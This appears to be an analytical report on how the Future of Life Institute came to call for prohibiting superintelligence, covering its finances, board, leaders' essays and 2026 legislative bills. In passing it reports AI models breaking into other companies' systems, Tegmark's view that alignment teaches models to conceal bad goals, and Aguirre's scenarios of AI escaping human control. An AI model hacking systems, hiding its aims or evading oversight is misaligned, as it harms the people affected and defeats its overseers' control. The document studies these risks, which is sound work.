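By May 2024, FLI supported a long moratorium on superintelligence, before nearly every event that might count as a political closing. Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the end of Biden's order, and FLI's alliances with Bannon, Beck and the unions all came later, so they cannot have caused the demand. At most, waning support for AI regulation in Congress that spring might have contributed, but the objections there were to licences, a much weaker measure than a moratorium.

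Politics explains much better how FLI changed its demand between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 moratorium was to last until there had been "global deliberation and consent". The Statement asks for "strong public buy-in", which pollsters can measure in a week and politicians can easily understand. FLI also dropped the 15-year minimum and the pause on frontier training runs. This made the demand easier to sign, because a conservative who worries about China can oppose superintelligence without agreeing to stop the next model from an American lab. FLI gave up some of what it wanted and gained a much wider group of supporters, as often happens in coalition politics.

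The launch date is harder to attribute to political events. The repeal, the Paris summit and the pre-emption vote all came between January and July 2025, early enough for FLI to have planned a response, and its pollster was interviewing people by late September. But the organisers told TIME that they had acted because superintelligence might be close, and a campaign with hundreds of prominent signatories takes months to assemble whatever prompts it. The political events made 2025 a good year to go to the public but did not require an October launch.

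### Bills and appeals in 2026

In 2026 politicians began proposing prohibitions. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

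*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, goes considerably further than FLI did in the Statement. Its ban is permanent, with no provision for scientists and the public to lift it. It also defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. By the usual definitions that covers AGI, which FLI left out of the Statement.

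In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September. It would make it a crime to develop systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or get round human authorities. Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Britain's Parliament rarely passes a private member's bill without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often use such bills to raise awareness. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* considered the American bill unlikely to progress because it ran against the agenda of Trump and the Republican majority in Congress.

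FLI's coalition may have made these bills easier to propose, but incidents with AI systems seem to have mattered more. Sanders and Casar pointed to that summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Ted Lieu had wanted to see a specific threat in 2024, and OpenAI's models provided one when they hacked into a major repository of computer code. In July 2026, after the hack, he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to let the government order the shutdown of dangerous systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

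Later that September, AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the appeals and argued that every country should immediately license AI companies, impose liability for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities (particularly recursive self-improvement), and exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements.

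When dozens of leaders were worried and two legislatures had bills on the way, Aguirre asked for measures that governments already apply to other industries and did not use the word "prohibition". If openings made FLI more demanding, he should have pressed hardest for the prohibition then. But he had not become much more moderate. His licensing rule would require a company to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before developing it. Like FLI's 2023 scheme, the rule would in practice ban superintelligence until someone could give that guarantee.

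## The cryptocurrency gift of 2021 and what it paid for

FLI could afford to take its case to the public in 2025 because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it tokens with a market value of about $666 million in May 2021. FLI had spent less than half a million dollars in 2020. It had the new money for almost two years before it asked AI companies to stop anything, and its spending rose most after it had already backed a 15-year moratorium, so the money does not seem to have radicalised it.

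### From tokens to dollars

The tokens were Shiba Inu, a "meme coin" that began in August 2020 largely as a joke. Fortune (2021) reported that its founder, who uses the alias Ryoshi, said he had given Buterin half of all the tokens and that the coin would survive as long as Buterin did not sell them. Buterin had not asked for the tokens. In a post covered by CoinDesk (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*), he recalled thinking that the creators wanted to use his name in their marketing.

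When the tokens' paper value passed $1 billion, Buterin hurried to get rid of them before the price collapsed. He sold what he could and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. He then divided the remaining tokens equally between CryptoRelief, which funded medical infrastructure in India, and FLI.

The $666 million is a book value, the number of tokens multiplied by their market price at the time of the gift. There were too few buyers for anyone to sell that many tokens at that price. According to Fortune, the price fell 33% after Buterin's donation to India alone. Buterin expected FLI to raise between $10 million and $25 million from its share, but he says it raised roughly $500 million.

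FLI's tax returns fit his figure fairly well. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, gives the book value as $665.8 million. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a summary of FLI's returns, shows a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If all of that loss came from the tokens, FLI realised about $542 million. It ended the year with net assets of $537 million.

FLI's investments lost another $150.8 million in 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position, December 31, 2023 and 2022*. Shares and cryptocurrencies both fell that year, and the statements don't separate the losses on each. FLI also made $372.7 million of grants in 2022, which left it with only $11.6 million of its own.

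### Where the $372.7 million went

At least half of the grant money went to two new organisations that FLI had set up itself: $162.6 million to the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for people seeking grants, wrongly dates both gifts to 2025. Lightcone's first tax return, reproduced on the data site Siviq, shows the same sum arriving in 2022, and Cause IQ records the other grant in the same year.

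Three smaller grants on Kindora's list also seem to date from 2022. The Improve the News Foundation received $2.95 million for work on the "informational ecosystem", a biodiversity project received $1.1 million, and a fellowship programme for machine-learning researchers received about $160,000. With the two large grants, the five total $192 million.

The other $181 million, almost half of the total, has no named recipient on the list. FLI may have sent it abroad, since Kindora lists only American recipients and US charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule. FLI's *2022 Grants* highlights only some of that year's awards. The gap matters because the money could be a second reserve as big as Lightcone, or FLI could have given it away for good.

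Lightcone is in practice FLI's endowment. In 2022 it had no employees, and its four directors (Tegmark, Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn) all sat on FLI's board. Its only grant that year was $10 million to set up a donor-advised fund, which holds money for charity while the donor recommends where to send it. Lightcone ended the year with $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities.

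The money has since been coming back. FLI received $21.1 million in 2024, nearly all of it in donated investments, and $45.2 million from Lightcone in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements, December 31, 2025* note that one donor supplied 99% of that year's income. FLI's balance sheet is therefore a poor guide to its wealth. At the end of 2023 it showed net assets of only $1.2 million, when FLI could draw on a foundation with more than a hundred times as much.

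### What FLI spent each year

FLI's total spending varies widely because of its grants, some of which only moved money between related organisations. Its spending on its own programmes and administration is a better measure of its activity. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from its tax returns and accounts. The 2021 grants figure includes only the grants that Intellispect lists, so the figure for FLI's own work that year may be slightly too high.

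| Year | Total spending | Grants | Own programmes and administration | Marketing and communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.47 | | | |
| 2021 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 2.7 | |
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 6.3 | |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 0.96 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 10.1 | 1.86 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 | 5.79 |

The comparison with 2020 overstates the gift's effect, because 2020 was an unusually lean year. FLI spent an average of $2.1 million a year from 2015 to 2019. Even so, by 2025 it was spending about nine times that average on its own work and administration.

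About $6.5 million of FLI's 2023 grants seem to have gone to Lightcone, judging by the yearly counts and totals in Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*. Excluding that transfer, spending grew almost 80% between 2023 and 2024, from $9.8 million to $17.4 million, compared with 7% in the table.

Money could have changed FLI's demands in several ways. It could have paid for staff and campaigns that made bolder demands practical. It could have freed FLI from relying on donors with ties to AI companies, who might not have liked a call to stop. Or FLI might have found that radical demands attracted money. Each would have shown up differently in the accounts.

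### Staff and campaigns

If FLI had wanted a halt all along and lacked only the means to campaign for one, it should have started campaigning soon after May 2021. It did grow much larger. Its tax returns show no salaries before 2021 and about $2 million in salaries in 2022. By 2024 it had 29 employees, and its payroll reached $5 million in 2025.

The money also enlarged FLI's work with governments, which had begun before the gift. In June 2020, during its poorest year since 2014, FLI had urged the European Commission to plan for future AI. It opened its Brussels office around the time of the gift, and by 2024 it was spending about $1.6 million a year on policy work in Europe. FLI followed the AI Act article by article for three years, which few organisations with a budget of $2 million could have done.

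But FLI did not use its new wealth to demand that AI companies stop. In 2021 it gave $3.25 million for "truth-finding tools" and $120,000 to The Future Society, another nonprofit, for advocacy on the AI Act. It also put $10 million into the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds. In 2022 it relaunched its podcast and published an open letter against nuclear escalation, which more than a thousand people signed, according to its *2022 Annual Report* (2023). Much of this work had little to do with AI.

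FLI could also have published its next two demands, the Pause letter and the 2024 position with its 15-year moratorium, on its old budget. An open letter is cheap, and FLI had managed a successful one in January 2015 with hardly any money. The 2024 position is a page on a website. Money may have helped to spread the Pause letter, but FLI spent less than $1 million on marketing in all of 2023.

FLI's marketing spending tripled in 2025, to $5.8 million. Marketing rose from 13% of FLI's spending on its own work in 2023 to 18% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, so FLI was changing how it worked as well as growing. The accounts do not show how much of this went on the Superintelligence Statement, which came out in October 2025, but a campaign of this kind would have been far beyond FLI's means before the gift.

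But FLI could have afforded such a campaign much earlier. Lightcone had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, three months before the Pause letter. Between then and 2025, FLI's leaders came to want to spend more, and they increased spending most after they had settled on a moratorium. The demand for the longer halt, at least, seems to have led to the spending. The money then let FLI seek public support on a large scale.

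FLI's grants to other organisations rose by $19.5 million in 2025, about two-thirds of its total increase in spending, but the audit does not name the recipients. The 2024 grants give some idea of FLI's interests. That year FLI gave $2.5 million to a group of projects that included Encode, the journalism organisation Tarbell, and university research on nuclear war, and $750,000 to the Federation of American Scientists to study AI and global risk.

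Some of the 2024 money went to organisations close to people who grade AI companies for FLI's AI Safety Index. Sneha Revanur, one of the graders, runs Encode, which was among the recipients. Stuart Russell, another grader, helped to found the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which received $1.5 million, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose work received $365,000 through another charity. This funding is not evidence that either of them graded unfairly, and Russell held his views long before the grants. But the companies could reasonably object that FLI both chose the graders and funded their organisations.

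FLI also paid Bryson Gillette $1.1 million for communications work in 2024, according to the copy of that year's return on Siviq. The firm then ran the poll that FLI released with the Statement. Firms often do both kinds of work for a client, but the payment is one more reason to rely on the poll's full wording and results instead of the headline.

### Freedom from donors

A nonprofit that depends on a few donors may avoid demands that would offend them. FLI depended on a few donors before 2021. It usually received between $2 million and $3.5 million a year in contributions, and in 2020 it received only $482,000. Elon Musk, who paid for its first research grants, had also helped found OpenAI. A donor with money or friends in the industry might well have objected to a call for AI labs to stop.

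The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin's donation as "unconditional" and says it "helps to guarantee our independence". It also says that FLI refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build AGI, and that Buterin has no formal or informal part in FLI's decisions. The one donor FLI admits can influence its positions is Tallinn, because he has been on the board since it began.

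Little evidence suggests that donors had been restraining FLI. Musk signed the Pause letter, so he is unlikely to have tried to prevent it. Tallinn has invested in AI companies and still sits on the board of FLI, which wants to prohibit what some of them are building. FLI's leaders may have held back before 2021 for fear of offending donors, even if none complained. Such self-censorship would not appear in the accounts, but it does not explain why they waited 22 months after the gift.

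FLI's treatment of Buterin is better evidence of its independence. He raised his concerns with FLI several times before criticising it in public, and FLI did not change course. An organisation hoping for a second gift would probably have tried harder to satisfy him. FLI does not need to satisfy any outside donor, because nearly all its income comes from a foundation that members of its own board initially ran.

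FLI's financial independence also leaves few people who can make it reconsider. Most charities have to persuade their supporters each year that the work is worthwhile, but if FLI's leaders are wrong about superintelligence, they won't learn it from a fall in donations. Independence helps explain why FLI could hold to an unpopular position. It doesn't explain why its leaders chose this one, since they would have been equally free to keep writing principles with the AI companies or to spend everything on preventing nuclear war.

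Their freedom may also run out. It seems likely that Lightcone supplied all the investments FLI received in 2023 and 2024, because FLI says it covered its 2024 costs from its endowment. If so, Lightcone would have had about $84 million left after the 2025 grant, not counting investment returns or grants to anyone else, which would last less than two years at the 2025 rate. Returns have probably stretched it further, and FLI may have access to some of the missing $181 million. If it does not, it will have to raise money from outsiders again, and donors' opinions will matter more.

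### Whether radical demands brought in money

The gift is poor evidence for another possible explanation, that FLI became more radical because donors like bold aims. By 2021 FLI had campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it had not asked AI companies to halt their work. It won Buterin over with a roadmap that covered all the major existential risks, including those from biotechnology and nuclear weapons, and what he called "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives". He also expected to give $25 million at most, so he can't have meant to finance a political campaign costing hundreds of millions.

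FLI's later demands haven't attracted much money from other donors either. Leaving aside donated investments, FLI received about $625,000 in contributions in 2023, the year of the Pause letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements, December 31, 2024 and 2023* show that this fell to about $87,000 in 2024, when FLI backed the moratorium. In 2025 it received only $37,000 from donors other than Lightcone. FLI did only "limited fundraising" in 2024 and none in 2025, so the figures don't show that radical demands put donors off. But if FLI had adopted its demands to raise money, it would surely have asked for some.

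FLI's leaders have gained personally from the gift, and a sceptic might suspect that this affected their judgement. Tegmark and Aguirre took no pay from FLI before 2021. In 2024 FLI paid Aguirre about $475,000, and a related organisation paid Tegmark $458,000. According to FLI's tax return, independent board members set the pay by comparing it with pay at similar nonprofits and in people's previous jobs.

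Tegmark's and Aguirre's salaries gave them a reason to keep FLI going, but not to call for a ban. Tegmark already received $466,000 and Aguirre $391,000 in 2022, when FLI was proposing amendments to a European product-safety law. They would presumably have earned about as much if FLI had continued to do only that.

The money could still have raised their ambitions in a less calculating way. People with $500 million are more likely to consider changing national policy than people with $2 million a year. According to Buterin, FLI justified its political work partly by the need to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies, which a small charity would have been unlikely to try. The money probably did have this effect, but it could have pushed FLI towards any large project, and its leaders chose this one because of their opinions about AI.

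### Buterin's account of the pivot

Buterin published his criticism on 13 March 2026, nine days after FLI released the Pro-Human AI Declaration. He described "an internal pivot" after which FLI treated "cultural and political action as a primary method", which differed from the approach he had supported. Malwa reports that FLI told Buterin that AGI was advancing quickly and that it had to respond aggressively to the companies' lobbying. FLI has given the same reasons publicly, so Buterin's account supports shorter timelines and the companies' conduct as causes of the change, even though he disagrees with the result.

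FLI's accounts support Buterin's claim that it pivoted, with some qualifications. Marketing took up a growing share of FLI's own spending, and its early grants were closer to the roadmap than its later campaigns were. But FLI was already lobbying in Brussels before his gift, and it was still funding research on nuclear war and biodiversity in 2024. It added a large public campaign to its varied projects, and the campaign came to dominate.

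Buterin's first objection is that FLI relies on safeguards that are easy to defeat. His example is its work on biological risks, where FLI wants AI models and machines that make DNA to refuse dangerous requests. He called this approach "very fragile" because users can trick a model with clever prompts or retrain it. He fears that people who discover this will demand a ban on open-source AI and end up helping one supposedly responsible company dominate the world.

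The first half of this argument is strong. Anyone who can download a model can remove its safeguards, so a government that relies on models to refuse harmful requests will be tempted to restrict downloads. FLI's 2023 proposal would have required official approval before anyone trained a very large model, whether or not they meant to release it openly. The second half fits FLI less well, because FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence for every company, including the responsible ones, and has accused all the leading labs of racing. Buterin's warning applies better to people who want a trusted company to win the race.

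His other objection is harder for FLI to answer. He argued that when governments restrict a dangerous technology, they usually exempt their own national security agencies, which are often a source of the danger. He gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. If a ban on superintelligence exempted the military, governments could still build it, perhaps in secret. FLI's Statement makes no exception for governments, but governments would write and enforce the law, and FLI cannot prevent them from adding an exemption.

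Buterin still approved of some of FLI's work, including its research on keeping AI from concentrating power. He was also "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he said united conservatives, progressives and libertarians. That is a little surprising, because the Declaration is itself cultural and political action and repeats the Statement's prohibition. He seems to object mainly to regulation that hands power to governments and a few companies, and less to FLI's wish to avoid superintelligence.

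### The critics' case

Others have objected to the size of the fortune and to how few people control it. Politico brought the gift to wider attention in March 2024, and in 2025 David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, attacked the small number of wealthy donors behind groups that want to regulate AI. On this view, the apparent public concern about superintelligence is largely the work of a few rich people who can pay for research, polls, advertisements and activists.

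The critics are right that FLI is not a mass-membership organisation. It says it has received more than 1,500 donations since its early days, but one man's gift is far larger than all the rest. In 2025 almost all of its income came from one related foundation. More than 134,000 people have signed the Superintelligence Statement, but in the year it came out, outside donors gave FLI the equivalent of less than 30 cents per signature.

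Their argument is weaker if they mean that the donor directs the campaign, because Buterin dislikes much of what FLI does with his money. More accurately, FLI's founders direct it and can spend the fortune largely as they wish. That may be no more reassuring to people who worry about unaccountable influence.

FLI has also spent less than the size of the gift suggests. It spent about $80 million in total from 2023 to 2025, including the $6.5 million that apparently went to Lightcone, although Malwa wrote that it was deploying "hundreds of millions of dollars". Only $8.6 million of the total was for marketing. FLI paid outside lobbyists about $278,000 in 2024, or 1.6% of its spending, though that excludes its own policy staff. By comparison, the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in backing.

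FLI's $8.6 million of marketing could not have created the public opinion that FLI cites, because support for a pause was already widespread in the spring of 2023, when FLI had barely begun to advertise. FLI could use the money to find out what people thought, gather well-known supporters, and bring both to politicians' attention.

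## The convictions of the institute's leaders

The cryptocurrency gift left FLI's founders free to do what they thought best, so the institute's positions depended largely on their convictions. Tegmark and Aguirre have published their views on superintelligence at length. They feared it well before they asked anyone to stop building it, so that fear alone cannot explain the move to prohibition. If their convictions do explain it, either they changed their minds about something or an old conviction came to have new implications.

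### A board of five

A nonprofit's board normally hires the chief executive and approves the budget, so directors with other loyalties can object when the executive gets carried away. FLI's board still consists of its five founders. Three of them are the institute's two leaders and Meia Chita-Tegmark, the board secretary, who is married to Tegmark. The other two, Jaan Tallinn and Viktoriya Krakovna, could not outvote them. FLI also does not depend on outside donors who might object.

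Under this arrangement, a view that Tegmark and Aguirre share can quickly become FLI's view. In its 2024 position, FLI listed Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* and Aguirre's essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* among its educational work on superintelligence. Aguirre had published the essay about six months before FLI backed the 15-year moratorium. On the same page, FLI named two projects it works with to improve public information. Aguirre helped create one, the forecasting site Metaculus, and the other, the Improve the News Foundation, grew out of a news website that Tegmark and his team developed. The founders' interests had therefore been becoming FLI projects even in fields that have little to do with a ban.

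The two leaders have also exchanged some responsibilities. Tegmark was president when Albergotti interviewed him in September 2023 and still was in May 2024, by which time Aguirre was executive director. Aguirre has since become president and chief executive, while Tegmark is chair. The Future of Life Institute's staff profile, *Anthony Aguirre*, lists his new title, but its biography still calls him executive director and secretary of the board. Aguirre's promotion gave more formal authority to the leader with the stricter written proposals, but FLI had backed the moratorium before his promotion.

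### Tegmark before the Pause letter

Tegmark took superintelligence seriously from the start. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Tegmark called the book "generally awesome" in an online post. He questioned only Bostrom's view that an AI would naturally tend to keep its original goals. His doubt is not very reassuring, because an AI that drifts away from its goals could also drift away from good ones.

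In 2017, the year of the Asilomar Principles, Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a popular book about what might happen after AI overtakes people. The book describes a dozen possible futures, some of them pleasant, and invites readers to choose. In one, which Tegmark named "1984", a surveillance state permanently bans some kinds of AI research. FLI has never proposed enforcing a ban like that, but a reader in 2017 would not have guessed that he would spend the next decade campaigning for a prohibition.

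He explained his purpose five years later in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Wiblin and Harris (2022) published on 1 July. He wanted people to discuss which future they would like, just as he asks students who come to him for career advice what they hope for rather than what diseases they might catch. He also said that choosing a destination should not be left to "tech nerds, like me". He was therefore already thinking about public consent in 2017, as a conversation about where to go, and by 2025 FLI's documents had made it a condition for going any further.

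The same interview is the best evidence of what Tegmark believed just before FLI began asking for halts. Five months before ChatGPT's release, he already called the course of AI "the worst-case scenario". He had hoped that human-like abilities would be hard to build, leaving more time for safety research, and that the builders would understand how their systems worked. Instead, companies had found that a fairly simple design kept improving as they added data and computing power, and nobody understood the results.

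Tegmark still had a technical plan. A company would train a system that nobody understood, and researchers would then extract what it had learned and rebuild it in a form people could check. His group at MIT had written a program that took an hour to work out from astronomical data that planets move in ellipses, which had taken Johannes Kepler four years. But a short formula describes an ellipse, and the AI systems he was worried about had some 200 billion adjustable numbers.

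Tegmark saw the appeal of a halt but did not think it would happen. He told Wiblin that it was "hard to envision a situation where we as a species decide to stop", even briefly, to make the systems safe. He also distrusted the industry before it ignored the Pause letter. Tobacco and oil companies had grown rich enough to capture their regulators, he said, and technology companies had begun to do the same. He thought that whichever company built AGI first might take over the government that was supposed to restrain it.

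By March 2023 he had become more hopeful that people could bring about a halt. Nine months earlier he had believed that AI was moving too fast for safety, but he had treated a halt as something hardly anyone could imagine. In the podcast he recorded hours before FLI published the letter, he said that enough public pressure could slow the race, because every country would come to see that an AI nobody controlled was bad for everyone. He was already calling it a "suicide race" rather than an arms race.

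His tone had changed too. He had warned students against dwelling on disasters, but in an essay for TIME that year he compared the public's attitude toward superintelligence to that of the people in the film *Don't Look Up*, who ignore an approaching comet. Dupré quoted him in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"* as saying that "we're living the movie".

### Tegmark's case against racing

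Tegmark gave his fullest argument in October 2024, in *The Hopium Wars* ("hopium" is slang for false hope). He argued against a strategy that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the "entente", in which democracies build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries, and use their lead to win military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that join them.

Tegmark argues that if the West races to build AGI, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He thinks AGI, whenever it arrives, will probably come before anyone can control it, in which case the country that builds it first will lose everything along with its rival. His MIT group had worked on safety since 2017, and he considered a solution in time "highly unlikely" if companies kept scaling up. He thought most of what companies called alignment trained a model not to say bad things rather than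 not to want them, and compared this to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his opinions.

The gain from winning the race rather than losing it can be written roughly as:

gain from winning = chance that the winner keeps control × (value of dominating − value of being dominated)

Amodei and Tegmark agree that AI could escape human control, but they disagree about how likely this is, and most of their disagreement over strategy follows from that. The value of winning a race depends on the chance that the winner can control what it builds. In an ordinary arms race that chance is close to 100%, so a country has a strong reason to want to win. If the chance is zero, it makes no difference who wins. If it is 5%, winning is worth only a twentieth as much as it would be with certain control, and racing probably lowers the chance further.

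Two commenters on the essay identified further difficulties. One thought the real question was whether losing control to AI was a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who expects dictators to win if democracies hold back may accept a substantial risk from the technology. The other objected to Tegmark's use of a line from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play". If one side stops and the other continues, AGI still arrives, so the winning move is an agreement.

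Tegmark thought that countries could start on their own. Each already requires proof that drugs and aircraft are safe, for the sake of its own citizens, and could do the same for AI. A developer would then have to quantify the risk of AGI before it could be approved, as nuclear operators must show that the chance of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. He wanted the rule to cover development as well as sale. Once the US and China had both adopted such standards, they would have good reason to press other countries to follow.

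Tegmark's argument from self-interest holds only for governments that share his estimate of the danger. A government that wrongly believes it can control AGI still has a reason to race to build it. He would have to persuade the leaders of at least two rival powers, which may be why his strategy relies so heavily on changing what people believe.

The essay also helps explain the 15-year moratorium, which shorter timelines explain poorly. Tegmark argued that people can get almost everything they want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads and personal tutoring, from "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs. He argued that AGI would add little to this for now, so it would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for it. Someone who thinks little is lost by waiting can ask for 15 years without a precise estimate of how long the preparations will take.

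He published the essay five months after FLI backed the moratorium, so it cannot have caused that decision. But he had probably held the view for some time, because he had been talking about a suicide race since March 2023 and FLI had mentioned a long "AI summer" of existing benefits in the Pause letter. The essay explains the reasoning behind the moratorium more clearly than FLI's policy page does.

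In a later post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark divided people who worry about AI into those who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first, and safely, and those who don't want anyone to race towards it. He had once brought both groups together by asking whether they thought AI safety mattered, but now he was asking whether they would help to build superintelligence.

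### Aguirre's two essays

Aguirre reached a strict position sooner than FLI did. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* came out in November 2023, eight months after the Pause letter. Aguirre set out its main argument in four steps:

1. AI development is a process that leads to general-purpose systems far more capable than people, or even than whole institutions.
2. People and their institutions cannot control such a system.
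3. The process therefore leads, with high probability, to humanity losing control.
4. After that, things may go well or very badly, and people will have no say in which.

He supported the first step by describing a feedback loop. Better AI attracts more money and talent, and helps to design chips, write code and train the next generation of AI. Little slowed this loop, he argued, because resources were abundant and there was almost no regulation. Developers should therefore expect AI to reach the level of human experts and then quickly pass it, if only by running many expert-level copies together at high speed.

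The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Aguirre defended by granting his opponents one success after another. He began with the problem that nobody knows how to make an AI care about what people want. A psychopath may understand perfectly well how to behave but not care, and training an AI to give acceptable answers may produce something similar.

Aguirre concluded that people would not be in control even of an AI that reliably did good, because people sometimes want to do harm and the AI would then have to disobey them. If the AI instead obeyed one operator perfectly, other governments would see that operator as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy the system. He expected this to end in a ruined world, a set of hostile powers with obedient superintelligences, or rule by whichever group won. As long as groups compete, each also has to hand more decisions to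 its AI to keep up.

Aguirre's point about benevolence is the least convincing part of his argument. An AI that refused to help with a massacre would be out of its owner's control, but most people would be glad it refused. Aguirre moves here from "the AI will not obey every order" to "humanity has lost control", which is a much larger claim. Courts and central banks disobey elected leaders, but people can still change the laws that govern those institutions. His point is stronger if nobody could correct the AI later, which might well be true of a system far more capable than every human institution.

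The early nuclear era is a partial test of Aguirre's argument about rivals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and nobody attacked it to take them away, but the Soviet Union built its own. Aguirre may therefore have overestimated the danger of immediate war, but the Soviet response matched one of the outcomes he listed, the spread to hostile powers.

In a footnote, Aguirre concluded that people could control superintelligence only if they solved a technical problem and the social problem of agreeing on who the "we" in control would be. The Superintelligence Statement has a condition for each, scientific consensus for the technical problem and public support for the social one. Causes outside FLI do not explain this pairing well. Short timelines and badly behaved companies are reasons to demand safety, but Aguirre had concluded two years before the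 Statement that safety would not be enough.

Nobody knew which generation of AI would be the last that people could control, so Aguirre wanted developers to stop before building it. He proposed capping the computation they could use for a single system at roughly the level of the largest systems of the time. He thought surprisingly little would be lost, because developers could still improve models of GPT-4's generation and many of the best scientific tools were far smaller. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

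He moved the line in *Keep the Future Human*, completed in March 2025, where he defined AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He thought a tool could have any two of these and remain manageable. He still wanted hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI, and he added strict liability for developers who combined all three properties, with lighter rules for less dangerous systems.

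His reasoning had also shifted a little, from whether people could control AGI to why anyone wants it. Companies and countries are racing to build AGI because they expect it to give them power. Aguirre thought it would absorb power instead, because its owners would have to delegate more and more to a system they could neither understand nor predict. The front page of the website for his essay *Keep the Future Human* advertises a sequel, *Control Inversion*, devoted to this claim. If he can persuade those racing, they will have much less reason to continue.

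The newer definition is easier to explain to lawmakers than a number of operations, but companies have a strong incentive to build AI that meets it. The most profitable AI would be general, highly capable and able to work alone for long periods, and Aguirre noted that companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". A rule that allows any two of these properties would need inspectors who can tell when a developer has added the third.

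Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human* under his own name, but FLI's staff helped to run it, and on its website he asks readers to send corrections to an FLI email address. He wrote that the missing ingredient was "political and social will", which would have to come from a widespread realisation of what was happening. Seven months after the essay appeared, FLI published the Superintelligence Statement with the support of hundreds of public figures, along with a national poll. The essay gives the reason for such a campaign, but it does not prove that FLI was already planning one.

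Both men also wanted to restrict open models, which anyone can download. Aguirre called an open release of smarter-than-human AI "astonishingly reckless", and The Decoder reported in 2023 that Tegmark compared sharing powerful models to distributing blueprints for biological weapons. Judging by these opinions, Buterin's later fear that FLI's approach would lead to restrictions on open-source AI was well founded.

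### The directors with ties to the companies

Tallinn has invested in companies that FLI now wants to restrain. He sat on DeepMind's board on behalf of its investors, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from a Singapore conference on AI. In May 2021, the month of Buterin's gift, he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. He has also joined the board of the Center for AI Safety and served on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

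An investor can influence an AI company from the inside, much as FLI tried to do with its conferences. But the prohibition FLI wants would outlaw the most valuable thing these companies hope to build. Tallinn could lose money on any stake he still held, so greed is a poor explanation for his support.

His investment raises the question of whether the AI Safety Index favors Anthropic, which has come first every time. Outside experts assign the grades, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on him, but competitors still have reason to complain that a director has invested in the top company.

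Krakovna had a different tie, as a research scientist at DeepMind while she sat on FLI's board. DeepMind exists to build AGI, and a moratorium on superintelligence would stop its work well short of its aims. FLI did not say in its 2024 position who had approved it, so readers cannot tell from the document whether she agreed, abstained or was outvoted. Her presence shows that FLI could turn against the industry's main goal without first cutting its last personal connection to the industry. It may also help to explain why FLI kept inviting the companies to improve their grades.

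### The earlier bans

FLI's leaders had been asking for prohibitions since 2015. That July, six months after the research letter, they published a letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 34,378 signatures for it, more than the Pause letter has. Several other letters followed.

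| Letter or pledge | Published | What the signatories wanted | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and robotics researchers | July 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | 34,378 |
| Scientists on nuclear weapons | 2017 | A UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons | 3,789 |
| AI and robotics companies | August 2017 | UN action on autonomous weapons | 110 |
| Autonomous weapons pledge | July 2018 | No machine to decide to take a human life | 5,218 |
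| Health workers | March 2019 | A ban on autonomous weapons | 276 |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | A halt to training beyond GPT-4 | 31,810 |

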